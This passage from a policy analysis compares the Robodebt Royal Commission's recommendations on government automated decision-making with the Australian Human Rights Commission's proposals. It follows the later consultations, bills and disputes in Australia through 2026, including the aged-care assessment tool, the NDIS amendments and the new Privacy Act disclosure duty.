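Neither the department's summary of chapter 17 nor the text of the chapter's two recommendations mentions the AHRC's 2021 report, though the full chapter may cite it. The Royal Commission's proposals and the AHRC's overlap considerably.

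### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

In recommendation 17.1, Holmes asked the Commonwealth to "consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. Where government uses automated decision-making:

- people affected by decisions should have a clear path to review
- departmental websites should state that automation is used and explain in plain language how the process works
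- business rules and algorithms should be available for independent experts to examine.

The government could comply with the first part by considering legislation and deciding against it. The three safeguards are worded more firmly, but departments would have no new legal duty to provide them unless Parliament legislated.

Business rules are the instructions a program follows, such as when to open a case and what to do if nobody replies. If Robodebt's rules had been published, any social security lawyer would have seen that the program relied on averaging. But critics had worked this out by early 2017, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. Publishing rules could expose a fault early, but someone would still need the power or the will to correct it.

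In recommendation 17.2, Holmes asked the Commonwealth to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decision-making. It would examine the technical aspects of each system and the system's effects on fairness, bias and ease of use.

The list does not include lawfulness. An auditor might well have found Robodebt unfair, but if it read its remit narrowly, it would not have had to examine the scheme's legal basis.

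### How the proposals compare with the AHRC's

| | AHRC, 2021 | Royal Commission, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that materially assists a decision, including rule-based automation | Automation in government services |
| Assessment before use | Compulsory HRIA | None in 17.1 or 17.2; other recommendations cover legal advice and consultation |
| Notice | To each person affected | On departmental websites |
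| Reasons | Existing rights confirmed, plus a technical explanation on request | No individual right; a general explanation and access to the rules |
| Review | Merits review, generally by an independent tribunal | "A clear path" to review, of no specified kind |
| Audit | Independent audit of current and planned systems, with published results | Continuing power to monitor and audit, with no stated duty to publish |
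| Oversight body | A new AI Safety Commissioner, plus an independent auditor | A new or expanded body |

The AHRC wanted most of its safeguards to be legal requirements, whereas Holmes left the government to decide whether to legislate. The AHRC also put more emphasis on explaining each decision to the person affected. Under recommendation 17.1, that person might have to find a general description on a website. According to iTnews, Holmes said elsewhere in the report that people should be told when a decision about them is automated and how to challenge it, but the recommendation does not require individual notices.

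Recommendation 17.1 goes further than the AHRC in opening up the rules of a whole system. An expert could examine them without waiting for someone to receive a debt, suspect an error and ask for an explanation. Neither 17.1 nor 17.2 gives people a right to have a human make the decision. Digital rights advocates wanted stricter rules like those in European data protection law, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

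The greatest difference is that Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 have no equivalent to the HRIA, which takes place before launch. Holmes dealt with early checks in other recommendations. Recommendations 15.1 to 15.3 would require budget proposals to state whether they need legislation, attach any legal advice on this, and record whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed and agreed with the advice. Recommendation 12.3 would require consultation with welfare advocates before changes to the social security system.

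These measures are narrower than an HRIA, but they fit Robodebt more closely. Social Services had already identified the legal problem, but ministers approved the scheme without seeing its advice. Attaching the advice to the proposal would have shown them the problem.

### The government's response

In November 2023 the government accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. On 17.1, it said it "will consider opportunities for legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework". This would include considering review pathways and transparency, both for the people affected and "to enable independent scrutiny". The government did not expressly promise to publish business rules or algorithms.

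The government made a stronger commitment in the introduction to the same document, where it said it "has committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" in line with the Royal Commission's principles, rather than only considering one. Neither passage sets a deadline or promises a bill.

On recommendation 17.2, the government said it "will ensure there is appropriate oversight of the use of automation in service delivery", but again promised only to "consider establishing a body, or expanding the functions of an existing body". It did say oversight would include checking that automated systems were used "in accordance with legislative protections", which partly fills the gap on lawfulness.

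The government accepted recommendation 15.2, on attaching legal advice to budget proposals, only in principle. It thought "clear, concise and succinct summaries" would help ministers more than complete advices. That leaves some of the risk in place, because the Cabinet had approved Robodebt based on a description that left out the legal problem.

The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (November 2024) lists recommendation 15.2 as "Implemented" and recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 as "Ongoing".

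## The AHRC's later submissions and the unfinished legal framework

Australia had no national Human Rights Act when the AHRC proposed one in March 2023, four months before Holmes reported. The Act would protect rights such as privacy and require public bodies to consider human rights earlier in their work. Brookes reported that the AHRC suggested this could have helped stop Robodebt. According to Biometric Update, AHRC president Rosalind Croucher called the "upstream aspect" crucial.

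The AHRC also argued that dealing with human rights early saves money, and cited Robodebt's A$1.8 billion settlement. That figure is actually the face value of the cancelled debts, but the scheme's net loss of about A$565 million also supports the argument. A duty to consider rights might not have changed the decision to go ahead, since officials already had legal advice against averaging and left it out of the Cabinet proposal.

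The AHRC addressed government ADM again on 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the Royal Commission's report, in a submission to the industry department on responsible AI. The submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), discusses ADM as part of transparency and the right to reasons, and has separate sections on HRIAs and an AI safety commissioner. All of these ideas come from the 2021 report.

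### The 2024–25 consultation

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) is the paper for a public consultation that ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It defines ADM as the use of technology, which legislation usually calls a "computer program", to automate a decision-making process. The definition includes both AI and programs that apply fixed rules, so it would cover a system like Robodebt whether or not that system counted as AI. The department noted that most federal ADM is the simpler, rule-based kind.

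The department had found provisions authorising ADM in 46 pieces of primary legislation, compared with the 35 statutes that Jobberns and Guihot counted. Some only authorise automation, while others include safeguards. The department cited a 2024 law on a register of text message senders as an example of a more complete set of safeguards. That law requires the regulator to announce on its website that it uses ADM.

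The paper asked nine questions about transparency, safeguards, exemptions and risk. Besides publishing general information, statistics or business rules, it suggested safeguards for each stage of a system's life:

| Stage | Options in the consultation paper |
|---|---|
| Before launch | A risk assessment, possibly as part of existing processes |
| While the system is running | Internal and external audits, regular updates, and a duty to take reasonable steps to keep decisions lawful |
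| When it makes a decision | Notice, reasons, referral of some cases to an official, and a power for officials to replace a wrong decision |
| After the decision | Tribunal review of every automated decision, with or without internal review, or only where a human decision would carry the same right |

The department gave a good reason for not relying on the last stage. Robodebt had shown that "considerable harm can occur before complaints-based processes" stop unlawful action.

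One option, which bears closely on the central fault in Robodebt, would require whoever authorises or controls a system to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions rest on grounds or information that an official could have used to make them. An official could not lawfully have found a debt from an averaged annual figure alone, so the person in charge of Robodebt would have had to ask whether the program could lawfully do so.

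Deciding which automated steps the framework should cover was harder. Courts generally treat only a final, operative determination as a "decision", but agencies also automate many of the actions that lead up to one. Robodebt's first letter, which asked people to explain a difference in their income, is probably an example. The department saw a case for covering such actions, but warned that this could impose costs on agencies without helping anyone. It also described officials who approve a computer's recommendation with little or no analysis, a practice that a framework limited to fully automated decisions would not cover.

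The paper also asked whether safeguards should vary with risk, and gave discretionary decisions as an example of higher risk. Robodebt might have looked fairly safe by that test, because the program only did arithmetic and exercised no discretion. A better measure would include how many people a system affects and what they could lose.

Exemptions could cause a similar problem. The department suggested them for national security, trade secrets and commercially valuable information. It also warned that publishing complete business rules could help people commit fraud, and suggested publishing principles or case studies instead. Robodebt was a compliance program, so its managers could easily have used the fraud argument to keep the formula secret. A published principle such as "we compare tax records with reported income" would not have revealed the averaging.

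### What the AHRC asked for

The AHRC's summary of its submission, *Use of automated decision making by government* (2025), lists five main recommendations:

- The government should implement recommendations 2 to 8 of the 2021 report.
- Agencies should have to carry out an HRIA before deploying an ADM system, especially one that uses AI, to assess its legality, transparency and human oversight.
- Agencies should tell people when they materially use ADM in decisions that affect them.
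- Agencies should give clear, understandable reasons for decisions made using ADM.
- The government should create an independent AI Commissioner by statute, to guide the ethical use of ADM, support education and ensure compliance across government and industry.

The AHRC's website dates the submission 29 September 2025, more than eight months after the consultation closed and five weeks after the department updated its consultation page with the results. This may be the date the AHRC put it online. The AHRC may also have submitted slightly late, since other organisations' submissions are dated shortly after the deadline. If it did wait until September, the department had already summarised everyone else's views.

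Most of the list repeats the 2021 report, whose recommendations 2 to 8 already include human rights impact assessments, notification and reasons. Those recommendations also include independent audits and merits review, which the summary does not list separately. The AHRC was asking for much the same safeguards four years later because the government had not introduced them.

The AHRC now refers to ADM and treats AI as a case needing particular care, whereas its 2021 report used "AI-informed decision making" for both. The new wording fits Robodebt better. The AHRC also now proposes an AI Commissioner instead of an AI Safety Commissioner. The new role, which includes ensuring compliance, sounds stronger than the mainly advisory one proposed in 2021, but the summary does not specify any power to stop a system.

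The AHRC cites Robodebt as a failure with lessons for designing new systems. But its five recommendations still do not expressly address the burden of proof, or departments that ignore a tribunal's reasoning in similar cases.

The AHRC wanted firmer rules than the department had suggested. The consultation paper mentioned human rights as one subject for a risk assessment, whereas the AHRC wanted a compulsory assessment devoted to them. The department thought that a new duty to give reasons could often duplicate existing rights. People affected by many welfare decisions already have a right to reasons, although they generally have to request them.

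The two also differed on oversight. The department said work on the framework would inform the government's later consideration of recommendation 17.2, on a body to monitor and audit ADM. The AHRC wanted a commitment to a new statutory office.

### Other organisations' views

The Commonwealth Ombudsman wanted the reform to start from whether automation is lawful. Its *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* says automation is inappropriate if it would breach the principles of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency, or statutory duties on privacy or human rights. This test is simpler than an HRIA, and Robodebt would have failed it. But someone would still have to apply it honestly, and the departments had told the Ombudsman in 2017 that the scheme was lawful.

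Santow, who led the AHRC's 2021 project, has continued to work on the problem from outside government. According to iTnews, he now co-directs the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The institute's *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* is dated 28 January 2025.

The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) also treats Robodebt as a warning about badly managed ADM. The association stressed that ADM and AI could make public services more efficient and accurate, and saw the consultation as a critical chance to address recommendations 17.1 and 17.2.

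The Law Council of Australia represents the legal profession. Its *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) praises the consultation paper and calls a framework "imperative" because the federal government increasingly relies on automation.

The information commissioner's evidence concerned compliance with the Freedom of Information Act, which already requires most agencies to publish operational information. In January 2026 the commissioner's office published a study of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use ADM, as iTnews reported. Only four agencies disclosed that they used it, and those four did not clearly explain how. Another nine mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it. A new duty to publish may therefore achieve little unless somebody enforces it.

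### The results of the consultation

The Attorney-General's Department spoke with 46 stakeholders and received over 40 submissions and 20 survey responses, according to its web page *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024, updated 22 August 2025). Participants included welfare and disability advocates, legal aid commissions, business groups, unions and academics.

The accompanying summary by the Attorney-General's Department reports broad support for notice, meaningful explanations, checks before launch, continued monitoring and clear routes to review. Participants wanted people to be able to intervene at several stages. They thought exemptions should be allowed only in exceptional cases, for purposes such as national security, law enforcement or protecting someone from harm. Unlike the consultation paper, the summary does not give commercial secrecy as an example.

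None of the 20 survey respondents thought the rules should be less strict for ADM than for human decisions. But 20 people are too few to represent the public, and those who answer a government survey on automation probably have a particular interest in it.

The summary does not say which options the government preferred, and describes the department as still "considering the development of a consistent framework".

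Safeguards of this kind could make it harder for a department to hide an unlawful method, but they would not remove some causes of the harm. The government had budgeted for billions of dollars in savings from Robodebt, and many of the people it pursued had little money or time to contest a debt. Carney considers harms specific to welfare as well as algorithmic justice, and uses a thought experiment to test a flawed automation project set after Robodebt.

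### The government's 2026 announcement

The government announced a set of AI safety priorities on 20 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The Australian Government's joint ministerial media release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, includes a priority, led by Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, to "develop a framework to better regulate" automated decision-making within federal agencies.

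The Attorney-General's Department had already said it was leading this work when it opened the consultation 20 months earlier. The release sets no deadline for the framework and does not mention an oversight body. It promises to "legislate" a duty of care for AI companies, but does not use that word for ADM. The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules* reports that Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service. A code might improve practice, but it would not necessarily give people enforceable rights.

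The government appears not to have introduced its own bill for the framework by early December 2026. Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI in August, but continued to deal with automation through separate laws. Under guidance from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts federal bills, new ADM provisions are now expected to include transparency requirements and safeguards. The guidance does not bind Parliament or add safeguards to older provisions such as section 6A.

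### Disputes over aged care, disability and welfare

Meanwhile, automation had caused new disputes. In aged care, the Integrated Assessment Tool became mandatory in November 2025. Human assessors collected information about an older person, and the tool used it to classify the person's eligibility for funding. The assessors could not override the result. iTnews reported that the tool had put many people on a lower level of support after they sought reassessment because their health had worsened.

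The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026. Working out how often the tool was wrong would also require the total number of assessments and the results of the reviews. The Ombudsman confirmed in April that it was investigating complaints.

The Senate then passed a bill that would require the tool to "support, not replace" the assessors' professional judgement, but the House of Representatives had not passed it when iTnews reported in July. By September there was a narrower fix for results that are "clearly incorrect", according to *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement by independent MP Kate Chaney. Patricia Sparrow, head of the Council on the Ageing, wanted people to have access to "a real person with authority to review and change" a decision, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

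Unlike Robodebt's online system, the aged care process always involved a person. But the assessor had no power to correct the computer, so human involvement gave little protection.

A 2026 bill to amend the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with disability, lets computer systems make "evaluative determinations", including exercising a discretion and making an evaluative judgement. Santow objected that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. Weisenberger (2026) reported in *Robodebt encore?* in August that the bill had passed, amid denials about automation and the role of the data company Palantir.

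That bill goes against the Administrative Review Council's 2004 advice on discretionary decisions, and authorises computers to make them before the general framework exists.

The closest parallel to Robodebt is the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which job seekers can lose welfare payments if they do not meet their obligations. The government suspended some of its most severe automated penalties after finding IT errors and failures to apply social security policy correctly. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* acknowledges that some decisions to cancel payments were unlawful. The department planned to restart the paused provisions in stages during 2026 and early 2027, each only once it was satisfied that the decisions and IT systems complied with the law.

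*‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October the department confirmed some penalties would resume the following week, with IT changes and better training. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making. The department was also preparing to consult on a separate "Digital Protections Framework". Unlike Robodebt's managers in 2017, it had stopped the affected penalties and publicly admitted a legal problem. However, people outside government still had to rely largely on the department's assurance that the problem was solved.

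### Kate Chaney's bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. It is based on a policy paper in *Automated Decision-Making in Government* (Chaney, 2026) that proposed a compulsory framework with "minimal, risk-based compliance requirements" for agencies.

The bill applies to significant automated action by federal bodies. It does not give agencies any new power to automate. Its main provisions, as summarised by computer in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), would:

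- prohibit unlawful automation and, with some exceptions, the automation of discretionary judgements
- require agencies to assess risks before automating
- give affected people notice and a meaningful explanation
- require a human override for high-risk systems and preserve existing routes to review
- create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman review and audit them.

These provisions cover much of what the AHRC wanted, though they use a risk assessment instead of an HRIA and the Ombudsman instead of an AI Commissioner. Using the Ombudsman would be quicker than creating a new body and fits recommendation 17.2, but it would give more responsibility to an office that failed to stop Robodebt. The ban on automating discretion conflicts with the policy of the NDIS bill, so Parliament would have to decide which should prevail, or use the exceptions to accommodate both.

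Chaney told the House that the government had accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 but "has not implemented" them. Chaney's statement also says the Royal Commission recommended a legislated framework, which slightly overstates recommendation 17.1, since it asked the government only to consider legislation. Chaney consulted more than 760 people in the electorate of Curtin and reports that over 80% of those surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them. The survey is evidence only of local concern.

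The House began the bill's second reading, the debate on its general purpose, on the day Chaney introduced it. OPAX records no later stage. A private member's bill is unlikely to pass the House without government support, because the government has a majority there.

### The new Privacy Act duty

Parliament has already passed one general rule on disclosing automated decision-making, as part of privacy reforms in December 2024. It takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Organisations must then include certain details of their automated decisions in their privacy policies. The rule covers decisions that use personal information and could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It binds federal agencies and private companies because the Privacy Act's principles apply to both.

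A privacy policy must describe the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of personal information used. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) was still working out its guidance in May 2026, when its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) asked for views on the scope of the duty, the form of disclosure and the use of other organisations' systems.

The duty would not have required Centrelink to reveal that it used income averaging. Centrelink could have said in its privacy policy that a program used tax and welfare records to identify overpayments, without explaining the calculation. The Attorney-General's Department also did not expect policies to disclose confidential details of systems for detecting wrongdoing, and the government presented Robodebt as such a system.

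Someone with a debt notice would benefit more from a right to ask for meaningful information about how a substantially automated decision is made. The government has agreed to create that right but left it for later privacy reforms, and in July 2026 it was still consulting on a second round of reforms.
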